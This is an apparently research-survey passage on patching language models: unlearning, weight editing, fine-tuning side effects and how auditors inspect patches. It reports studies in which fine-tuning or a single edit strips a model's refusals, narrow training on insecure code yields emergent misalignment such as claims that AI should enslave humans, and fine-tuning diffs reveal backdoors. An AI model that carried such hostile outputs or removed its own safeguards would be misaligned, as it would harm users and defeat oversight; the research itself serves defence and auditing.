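Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, varied the form much more. They tried to make models forget 200 famous people, then tested the same knowledge in four ways: plain questions, sentences with a blank, multiple choice, and answers spelled out letter by letter. The table shows how much, in percent, each method reduced the probability of the right answer on Llama 3. The last column gives the reduction for plain questions the model should still have been able to answer.

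| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| DPO towards refusal | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 33.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Concept edit | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 3.5 |

Both refusal methods used plain questions for training and had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. They also reduced answers to plain questions about other subjects by a third to a half. The models had largely learned to refuse a kind of question rather than to withhold particular facts. Gradient ascent and NPO used running text for training and were more effective on fill-in-the-blank questions. But making "1947" less probable has little effect on the probability of "B", even when B is the label for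 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

The concept edit is Ye and colleagues' own method. Like ROME, it computes a key for a name and changes the value stored under that key. The new value is the old one plus the difference between the model's vectors for two people, so the model treats one person as the other. After an edit redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model answered questions about King with facts about Trump.

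This method worked better than any other on Llama 3 across all four forms, and on Mistral it did best on two of the four. Still, it lowered the probability of the right multiple-choice option only from 71.5 to 54.0 percent. It also replaces the missing answer with somebody else's details, so if a developer redirected the woman to another private person, the assistant might give out that person's address.

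### Testing whether the knowledge is still in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Suppose the woman's house number could have been 14 or 41, and let Y be the true one. Unlearning has removed the number if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, whichever number was true. Writing θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning process, the condition is that the mutual information between the result and the answer is zero:

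```
I(U(θ), Y) = 0
```

Someone studying these weights would learn nothing about which number was right. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers look for signs that the information remains.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues examined the internals of two models after unlearning with DPO and with gradient difference. For each model, they chose ten well-known concepts from its pretraining text. They then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, five layers at a time, and measured how far its predictions returned to the original ones. A score of 1 means a complete return.

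Restoring the second MLP matrix, the one ROME edits, gave scores below 0.001. Restoring both the attention output and the vectors that the first half of the MLP feeds into that matrix gave scores above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the stored knowledge intact and changed only how the model retrieves it.

The near-zero score is good evidence that changes to the second matrix contributed little to the unlearning. The high score is weaker evidence, because the restored vectors came from the original model and already contained what it had computed about the question, so they could supply part of the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could recover the knowledge from the unlearned model alone.

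In a relearning test, the researcher trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the missing answers return. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on hazardous knowledge and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the earlier performance. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that further training raised the forget score for all three methods tested, on every dataset. Training on text close to the forgotten subject restored more than training on general text, but even barely relevant text had some effect.

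If the retraining text is close to the forgotten subject, the model may be learning the facts again instead of recovering them. Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule this out. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, then in each run retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so any improvement on the test facts must come from information that was still in the weights.

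They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers to Llama 3, at strengths that cost at most 5 percent of the accuracy on the retain set. The facts included the years of historical events, exam knowledge and hazardous knowledge, all of it learned in pretraining. Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

```
recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model
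```

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method, but guessing somewhat inflates this figure. Suppose the original model scores 80 percent on questions with four options. An unlearned model with 88 percent recovery scores 70.4 percent. A model with no trace of the facts would still score 25 percent by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31 percent. Measured from that floor, the unlearned model still recovers about 83 percent of the original's accuracy above chance.

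A high recovery rate shows that the method hid the facts. A low rate would be weaker evidence of removal, since a different attack might succeed. The result is also relevant to *LUNE*, because training on false answers was one of the three methods that failed. Deeb and Roger didn't train a LoRA addition, but a small addition seems unlikely to erase more than training the weights directly did.

Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on invented birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They found that tests on such knowledge may make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is a problem for benchmarks made of fictitious authors or contracts, which researchers like because they can control what the model has seen. The woman's address came from training data. If it was in the pretraining text, tests on pretrained facts are the better guide.

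### Edits where the model looks up a fact

These failures may occur because unlearning usually changes the wrong part of the model. Research on how models recall facts describes two stages. In lookup, MLPs add information about a subject to the vector at its name. In extraction, later components select the requested attribute and turn it into an answer. If an edit blocks only extraction, a question in a different form may still retrieve the fact by another route.

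In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits last longer when they target the place where a model looks up a fact. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3, and two sets of facts: the sports that 1,567 athletes play, and statements from CounterFact. For the athletes, they trained a classifier at each layer to predict the sport from the model's internal vector, and identified lookup with the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that act most strongly through those components.

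They fine-tuned only the lookup components so that the model would give a new, false answer, with added losses to preserve its knowledge of other facts and its performance on ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned in the same way components chosen by causal tracing and related methods, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of weights.

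Guo and colleagues report that edits at lookup held up better than the other methods when the question was asked as multiple choice. When they retrained the edited models on half of the edited facts, the other half returned more slowly or not at all in models edited at lookup. Classifiers also found less trace of the old answer in those models' internal vectors. Edits placed by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' findings.

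The two studies are compatible if an edit's immediate success and its durability depend on different things. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the answer, which is possible at many layers, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer could come back. Hong and colleagues provide some independent support, since they found in restoration experiments that ordinary unlearning mostly changed how the model retrieves a fact rather than what the MLPs store.

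Guo and colleagues also partly meet the standard that Wang and Veitch set for claims about location, because they trained every selection of components by the same method and included random selections. But their random MLPs were scattered through the model, while the lookup layers tend to be adjacent. Other groups of consecutive layers would be a fairer comparison, since they would show whether lookup matters or whether any group of adjacent MLPs would work.

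The test of durability was also fairly mild. In the tasks with 64 edited facts, retraining on half the set used only 32 facts, compared with 628 in Deeb and Roger's test. Another task changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, such as basketball, to golf. Retraining on half of the basketball players could teach the model to answer "basketball" for the rest, so a recovery there would not prove that the old facts had survived. The claim that lookup edits last longer is plausible and has reasonable support for small sets of simple facts, but it has not yet been tested under the hardest conditions.

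AlphaEdit's refusals may not be durable. AlphaEdit changes MLPs at the subject's name, roughly where the model looks up facts, but it chooses the new value by its effect on the output. Li and colleagues tested the refusals with reworded questions, not with retraining. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study that recovered the original answers from edited models' internal vectors, so an edit in the right place can evidently leave the old fact behind. Running Deeb and Roger's test on AlphaEdit would help settle whether editing removes more knowledge than gradient difference does.

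### Leaving the data out of training

The surest way to meet Deeb and Roger's definition is to train the model without the address. The weights can't depend on it, provided the developer removes every copy from the training data and the model can't infer it from what remains. Researchers often use such a model as the standard that unlearning should meet. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed gradient-based methods up to mid-2026, including LoRA and localized editing, and concluded that none of them meets this standard.

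Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning: suppressing an answer, weakening the internal representation behind it, and making the model equivalent to one that never saw the data. They consider suppression enough for copyrighted text that someone might extract with ordinary questions. They require at least a weakened representation for memorized personal data, and equivalence for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. The middle standard seems too low for the woman's address if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

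Leaving data out also has limits, which depend on the kind of knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability after unlearning by combining harmless knowledge that it still has. The argument applies equally to a model that never saw the dangerous texts, since its training data would still include chemistry textbooks. A person's address can't be worked out from general knowledge, so Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning. They add that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while existing tests can only show how likely deletion is.

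No developer would retrain a large model just to remove one address. A developer who discovers a leaked customer file after training can delete it from the data for the next model, but has to rely on suppression in the current one.

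## Studies that look for side effects

A patch can pass its own test and still break something the test doesn't cover. Until 2024, researchers rarely tested weight edits for anything beyond efficacy, generalization and locality. They have since looked for lost abilities, weaker refusals and changes in general behavior, though not with every kind of patch.

### Gradual and sudden collapse

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editors on GPT-2 XL and the first two Llama models, using eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis. With ROME, scores fluctuated and gradually fell as edits accumulated. With KN, an editor that changes individual neurons linked to a fact, a single edit brought every score close to zero.

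They attributed the side effects to the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10 percent of the entries in the update exceeded 17.1 percent of the weight they changed. After 15 edits, 52.2 percent did. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40 percent of entries with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. It preserved over 94 percent of the edits' efficacy and generalization and protected performance on most of the other tasks, but sentiment analysis remained a problem.

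*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes two phases of damage. At first, nearly every ROME edit to GPT-J succeeded, but the model got steadily worse at recalling neighbouring facts and slowly forgot earlier edits. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits and fail unrelated tasks. After that, new edits no longer worked reliably.

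A single "disabling edit" caused this sudden failure, not the accumulation of earlier edits. When the researchers applied the same edit to an untouched model, it did the same harm and moved the weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary edit. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), by the same first author, later traced such edits to irregularities in ROME's code, so recent comparisons use a repaired version.

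No single MEMIT edit disabled a model, but GPT-J still collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits made one at a time. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) continued to 10,000 edits with three editors, including ROME and MEMIT. The models then answered every input with an empty string or random characters. In tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, larger models lost their abilities more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

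### How repeated edits enlarge a matrix

The norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix rose under all four kinds of editor tested on GPT-2 XL, while the norms of the other matrices did not change.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why this growth feeds on itself. They take the simplest version of ROME's formula, with the identity matrix in place of C. An edit then changes the squared norm by

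```
‖W'‖² − ‖W‖² = (‖v*‖² − ‖Wk*‖²) / ‖k*‖²
```

The edit replaces the matrix's output for k\* and leaves its output for perpendicular inputs alone, so the change in the squared norm depends only on the lengths of the old and new values. In the earlier two-by-two example, W has a squared norm of 2, the old value (1, 0) has a squared length of 1, and the new value (1, 3) has a squared length of 10. The formula therefore gives a squared norm of 2 + (10 − 1) = 11. The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and its squared entries also add up to 11.

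The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Liu and colleagues found that new values were longer on average, and that the gap widened as the matrix grew. Each edit then adds a roughly constant percentage to the squared norm, so the growth compounds. If each edit added 0.1 percent, 5,000 edits would multiply the squared norm by 148 and the norm by 12. In a more extreme case from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of a matrix in GPT-J's layer 3 from 105.5 to 20,946.7.

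A larger matrix produces longer output vectors, and every layer adds its output to the same running sum. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured each component's share of the total length of these vectors in Llama 3. Layer 8 supplied about 1 percent before editing, 7 percent after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40 percent after 10,000 MEMIT edits. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85 percent. Later layers then received a sum to which all the other components contributed very little.

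Gupta and colleagues argue that this imbalance also helps edits succeed, because the edited layers override what the rest of the model computes. That would explain why edits can keep succeeding while the model's other abilities decline.

Repeated editing also makes the matrix more sensitive to further changes. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracks the matrix's condition number, an upper bound on how much it can magnify a small relative disturbance. This number rose rapidly with every editing method tested, so the 201st edit is likely to disturb the model much more than the first did.

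### Editors that restrain the growth

Gupta and colleagues' editor, ENCORE, adds two restraints to MEMIT. The first stops the search for the new value v\* as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one in every test context. Without this rule, three editors pushed the average probability of new facts in Llama 3 to between 0.75 and 0.99, whereas the unedited model gave facts from its pretraining an average of 0.49. The second restraint adds a penalty on the total distance from the unedited matrix W₀:

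```
λₙ × ‖W' − W₀‖²
```

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, ENCORE had 88.8 percent efficacy, compared with 49.7 percent for MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues report no noticeable loss on six unrelated tasks.

Liu and colleagues instead rescale every new value to a fixed length, which they measure beforehand with trial edits on the original model. If the matrix grows, its old values become longer but the new ones do not, so further edits start to shrink it. They tested this on Llama 3 with one CounterFact edit at a time.

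| Editor | Edits before collapse | With fixed-length values |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in 20,877 edits |

PRUNE is the method from *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. AlphaEdit lasted ten times as long as the other editors without the change, so its restrictions help in practice, despite the weak projection. But three of the four editors still collapsed with fixed-length values, so controlling the norm isn't enough by itself to prevent collapse.

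Early edits may help later ones. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports this for editors with a certain normalization step, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits in 200 batches. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, which applied one edit at a time, these two editors ended with only 60.1 and 65.4 percent efficacy on Llama 3. *HiEdit* (2026) also shows examples of failed edits and broken text from RLEdit and AlphaEdit after thousands of edits, but too few to tell how often this happens.

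The newer editors protect general ability better than they protect neighbouring facts. Over the entire CounterFact run, Liu and colleagues' best version kept most of Llama 3's scores on basic language tasks stable, but the share of neighbouring prompts for which the true answer remained the more likely of the two answers compared fell from 89.8 to 60.4 percent. A completely broken model would score about 50, so the edits removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. On Qwen2.5 the fall was smaller, from 86.2 to 73.2 percent.

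### Consequences that stay uncorrected

An edit can also fail to change other facts that depend on the edited one. For example, if an edit gives a country a new president, the model's answer about the president's birthplace should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test this and found that the editing methods did not change related facts consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

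This failure makes the model contradict itself. A patched assistant might give the painkiller's correct daily limit and then work out a dosing schedule from the old limit. A locality test won't reveal this, and it could even give the patch a better score if the tester mistakenly includes the schedule among the answers that should stay the same.

The contradiction can appear without any extra reasoning. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes ROME edits to GPT-2 XL that used questions from ZsRE. In about 70 percent of the successful cases, the model failed to give the new answer when it had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. For example, it gave the edited answer, 1904, when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

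### Whether factual edits weaken refusals

"Should We Really Edit Language Models?" concludes that even a few dozen factual edits can weaken a model's safety. However, it measures safety with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which asks it to classify statements as toxic or harmless. Neither test shows whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

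The results are also hard to interpret because many methods' scores improved after 100 edits, when some models were already losing other abilities. On multiple-choice questions, a damaged model that guesses can score higher than a working model that has learned the misconceptions.

Later research provides only indirect evidence. *SafeInfer* (2024) cites earlier findings that factual edits can introduce hidden harms, and tests its own safety method on a chat version of Llama 2 edited with ROME. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits intended to cause harm rather than the side effects of well-intentioned corrections.

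Weight edits can remove refusals when that is their aim. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), such an edit raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama 2 answered from 2 to 53 percent. The paper's edits for chat style lowered TruthfulQA scores by only 3 to 4 points. An edit that corrects one drug's dose seems less likely to affect refusals than an edit aimed at them, but thousands of factual edits might, since they enlarge a matrix that also processes harmful requests. Testing this would require counting refusals before and after ordinary corrections.

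### Safety lost through fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples removed much of its resistance to harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less severely. After the chat version of Llama 2 was trained on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent.

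The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Mixing safety examples into the new data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The painkiller patch's training set of medical questions and correct answers contains no refusals, so the developer should test refusals afterwards, even though every example is good.

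Narrow training on bad examples can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight, about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or otherwise misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

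Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough to cause it.

This result applies only partly to ordinary repairs, because a patch normally trains the model on good behaviour. Betley and colleagues' controls are the closest comparison. Training on secure code did not make the model broadly hostile, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the insecure code therefore seems to matter.

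A developer who trains the insulting assistant on civil replies has no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment. The risk is greater for a patch whose training data includes bad examples, by design or by mistake. *LUNE* trains a model on false answers, and SafePatching trains one of its copies to comply with harmful requests. A painkiller dataset that mistakenly listed dangerous doses would resemble the bad medical advice in Turner and colleagues' experiments. These similarities don't show that the patches cause broad misalignment, but their developers should test for it.

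### Knowledge close to the forgotten subject

Unlearning carries a different risk, because the knowledge a developer wants to remove may overlap with knowledge the model should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and used it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B. The model mostly kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its MMLU scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, because those two subjects are a small part of the exam.

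This is likely because RMU scrambles the internal vectors for hazardous text, and an introductory question about viruses probably produces vectors close to those for a dangerous one. To protect introductory questions, a developer has to include harmless material from the same field in the retain set.

No unlearning objective consistently does the least damage to knowledge similar to what is being removed. DPO towards refusals preserved more of this knowledge than gradient ascent did in the contract test in "Editing as Unlearning", but less in Ye and colleagues' tests on famous people. The least harmful objective therefore depends on the knowledge, the training data and how the test measures damage.

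Barez and colleagues point out that some hazardous knowledge also has beneficial uses, so removing it could make a model less useful even if the removal were perfectly precise. They add that unlearning may interfere with other safety measures, and that combining several measures can reduce performance more than any one alone. The woman's address is a simpler case because nobody needs the assistant to know it. The developer would mainly need to check that the assistant could still answer questions about public figures and about other people with the same name.

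### Side effects by type of patch

The table lists the largest or most relevant tests of each kind of damage. A dash means that none of these studies looked for that kind of damage. "Related knowledge" covers neighbouring facts and knowledge close to a forgotten subject, and "wider conduct" means behaviour outside the area the patch targets.

| Patch | General ability | Related knowledge | Refusals and help with harmless requests | Wider conduct |
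|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical edits to facts | Up to 20,877 edits; Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-J | Same edits and models | – | Truthfulness and toxicity tests only, after dozens of edits |
| Surgical edits against harmful replies | One edit at a time; Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | – | One edit at a time; Llama 3, Mistral | – |
| Fine-tuning on facts | 1,000 to 100,000 edits; Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 10,000 edits; GPT-J | – | – |
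| Fine-tuning on behaviour | 4,050 attacks; Llama 2, Mistral | – | Ordinary instruction data; Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6,000 coding examples; GPT-4o |
| LoRA on behaviour | 50 questions; five models, 2 to 14 billion weights | – | Customers' training data; Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 | Harmful advice; models from 0.5 billion weights |
| Unlearning | Hazardous knowledge; Zephyr-7B | Virology and security on Zephyr-7B; 200 famous people on Llama 3 and Mistral | Harmless questions; Llama 2 | – |
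| Learned prefix | MMLU; Llama 2, Llama 3, Aya-23 | – | – | – |
| Written instruction | – | – | – | – |

The dashes do not mean that a patch is safe. For instance, a written instruction does not change the weights, but it could still make an assistant refuse reasonable requests. Researchers have tested fact editors on far more edits than the other methods, partly because benchmarks supply thousands of short facts. The long record of damage from fact editors may simply reflect this heavier testing.

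A developer also cannot rank the patches by comparing their scores across studies, because the same method can score very differently from one paper to another. Liu and colleagues report 97.3 percent efficacy for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 after 19,086 ZsRE edits. Yang and colleagues measured 2.7 percent after only 3,000 edits to an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Liu's group followed the usual benchmark protocols, while Yang's scored freely written answers, and the groups may also have used different settings.

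The number of edits is also misleading. MEMIT collapsed after 400 edits to Llama 3 in Liu and colleagues' tests, yet it had 81 percent efficacy after 10,000 edits to Llama 2 in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The tests used different procedures as well as different models. Applying 10,000 edits in batches of 100 requires only 100 changes to the weights.

A patch can also avoid side effects because it barely works. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, a LoRA variant called RoseLoRA kept the general capability score at 57.4, the same as the unedited model, but it had learned only 1 percent of the 1,000 facts. A fair comparison would use each patch to repair the same flaw in the same model until all were equally effective on freely written answers, then measure every kind of damage against the unpatched model.

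## What an auditor can check after each kind of patch

A developer can run all these tests in private and publish only the good results. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a hospital that wants to use the assistant, has to identify what changed, test what the change does, confirm the developer's claims about it, and undo it if necessary. The kind of patch affects how much of this is possible, but access often matters more. An auditor with the weights from before and after the patch can compare them number by number, while one with query access can only send questions and read the replies.

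### With both sets of weights

With the model's weights from before and after, an auditor can test any kind of patch by running both versions on the same questions. The auditor can learn more from the change in the weights with some kinds of patch than with others.

| Patch | What the auditor finds | What the auditor can confirm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A readable sentence and identical weights | The exact wording | Delete the sentence |
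| Learned prefix | A few vectors that need not match any words, and identical weights | The prefix's length and position | Leave out the prefix |
| Separate LoRA file | The matrices B and A | Their rank and the matrices they act on | Detach the file |
| Merged LoRA | A low-rank difference in each adapted matrix | The same, by subtraction | Subtract the difference |
| ROME edit | A rank-one difference in one matrix | That no other weight changed | Subtract the difference |
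| Full fine-tuning | Differences in almost every matrix | That the weights changed, but not why | Restore the old weights |

An unlearning patch belongs in whichever row matches its technique. Identical weights don't prove the model is unpatched, since the developer could have left an instruction or a prefix out of the files. Storing merged weights in a 16-bit format introduces rounding errors, so the difference between a LoRA-merged model's weights and the original weights is usually only approximately low-rank.

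An auditor can recover the direction of the edited key k\* from a ROME edit, as well as the edit's location. Every row of the difference is a multiple of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, so multiplying C by any nonzero row, written as a column, gives k\* up to scale. In the two-by-two example, ROME added (3, −1.5) to the second row of W. Multiplying C by this vector gives (4.5, 0), which has the same direction as the edited key, (1, 0). The auditor could estimate C from Wikipedia text, as ROME does, then run a list of drug names through the model and look for the one whose key points in the recovered direction. If the developer made several edits to the same matrix, the auditor would first have to separate them.

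Undoing one edit among several is also harder than it appears from the table. Suppose the developer applies an edit D₁ and then computes a second edit D₂ on the changed weights, so that the layer returns v₂ for the key k₂. If the auditor then subtracts D₁, the layer returns v₂ − D₁k₂. The error is small if the two keys have little in common, but it could be large if the edits concern two similar drugs.

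### Reading the purpose of a fine-tune

Full fine-tuning changes millions of a model's weights, and an auditor has no obvious way to interpret them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the model's internal vectors can still reveal what the training was about. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer vectors. They converted these averages into related words. Adding the averages to the fine-tuned model's vectors while it answered unrelated questions also pushed its answers towards the subject of the training.

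The researchers gave these internal results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models' training data included false facts, harmful advice and a word-guessing game. With five prompts to try on both versions of a model, the agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91 percent of cases. An agent with fifty prompts but no internal results did so in 39 percent. On details, such as the particular false facts, the agent with internal results earned high grades for 30 percent of models, compared with 1 percent for the agent without them.

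However, the traces depend on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably name even the broad aim. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or nothing to detect. Adding ordinary text to the training data helped Gangadhar and Stratos protect a model's writing, but a developer who does the same for the painkiller patch may make it safer and also harder for an auditor to interpret.

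*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the original and patched models' scores for every possible next token on text unrelated to the patch, then lists the tokens whose scores changed most. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions of the weight difference and monitors the running model for activity along them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) aims to answer plain-language questions about a weight difference, but its tests focus on simple changes that a single answer can describe.

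A method can also miss a change because it examines the wrong matrices. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on. It ranks words by how strongly they match the changes fine-tuning made to the matrices applied to a layer's input. ROME changes a matrix that produces an MLP's output, so this ranking would have no changes to compare the words against.

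### MNEME and the search for side effects

Knowing the purpose of a patch doesn't tell an auditor what else it changed. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, try to find side effects without access to the training data. Their method, MNEME, has four steps:

1. Run both models on about 200 million tokens of general text or conversation and record their vectors at layer 14.
2. Train a small network, called a crosscoder, to rebuild both models' vectors from a shared list of roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time.
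3. Measure whether each feature became stronger or weaker after the patch.
4. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most, then assign the description to a subject such as chemistry.

The researchers used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then compared the subjects MNEME listed as affected with those whose MMLU scores had changed. MNEME was right for 92 to 98 percent of subjects, depending on the model, compared with 47 percent for random guessing. An auditor could find the same losses by running MMLU, so MNEME would be most useful for side effects that no existing benchmark covers.

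The evidence for that use is weaker. After fine-tuning on insecure code, MNEME identified 68.2 percent of the harmful behaviours that emerged. After training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, it scored 92.9 percent, slightly below the 94.1 percent that GPT-4o achieved by guessing from the kind of training. The paper's introduction gives lower figures of 50 and 85 percent for these two tests.

These scores also don't measure false alarms. In the insecure-code test, MNEME's accuracy equals its recall (the share of real side effects it found), and its precision is 100 percent. That combination is possible only if every test case was a real side effect, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. The figures for the Alpaca test fit the same pattern. An auditor choosing which of 100,000 features to examine needs to know how often the method raises false alarms.

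MNEME can also miss changes made above the layer it reads. The best place that Yang, Tang and colleagues found for fine-tuning Llama 3 on facts was a matrix in layer 22, and a change there can't affect the vectors at layer 14 for the same text. Minder and colleagues' method, which reads a middle layer, would miss it too. An auditor with the weights from before and after the patch can avoid this by checking which layers changed and reading the vectors above them. Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on unlearning and fine-tuning but not on surgical edits. They acknowledge that it finds correlations and can't prove that the patch caused a change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes a stricter procedure that separates the effects of fine-tuning from those of the new text, but this procedure requires the training data.

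### With only the patched weights

Someone who downloads a model from a public site may have no trustworthy original to compare it with. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what an auditor can learn from the edited weights alone. To trace an edit, they inserted 600 matrices into the model one at a time, each containing one known edit. They trained other weights so that the model, after reading five meaningless tokens, wrote the answer that the edit had inserted. They then tested the model on matrices with unfamiliar edits.

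To reverse an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one components ordered by size. They suspected that an edit would dominate the largest components, so they deleted those and checked whether the model then predicted the same next token as the original model. The ranges below cover the models tested with each editor.

| Editor | Matrices changed | New answer identified (%) | Original output restored (%) |
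|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 91–99 | 63–94 |
| MEMIT | 5 | 66–91 | 55–75 |
| MEND | 6 | Over 99 | Over 70 |
| AlphaEdit | 5 | 2–3 | 64–81 |

AlphaEdit is almost untraceable by this method. Youssef and colleagues suggest that it makes the new answer less dominant than ROME and MEMIT do. Its edits are also harder to isolate. To best restore Llama 3's outputs, the researchers had to delete 15 components after a ROME edit but 2,162 after an AlphaEdit edit. They found that deleting 15 components caused no loss of general ability, but that doesn't show that the same holds for deleting thousands.

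The restoration figures are also the best results over many settings, and an auditor who doesn't know the original answers can't tell how many components to delete. Removing an edit also doesn't always bring back the old answer. One edit made GPT-2 XL place a highway in Venezuela. The original model placed it in Georgia, but after the reversal the model placed it in Mexico. In the painkiller example, a partial reversal might produce a dose that is neither the original nor the edited one.

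*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that many edits share a pattern, using one trained mask that sets 4.5 to 15.3 percent of the entries in an edited matrix to zero, depending on the model and editor. The mask made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68 to 82 percent of the ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on. Applying the mask before editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98 to 38 percent. The paper concludes that these editors suppress facts by drawing excessive attention to the edited signal in later layers. Training the mask required the old answers and the original model's outputs, so an auditor would have to prepare it in advance on a clean copy.

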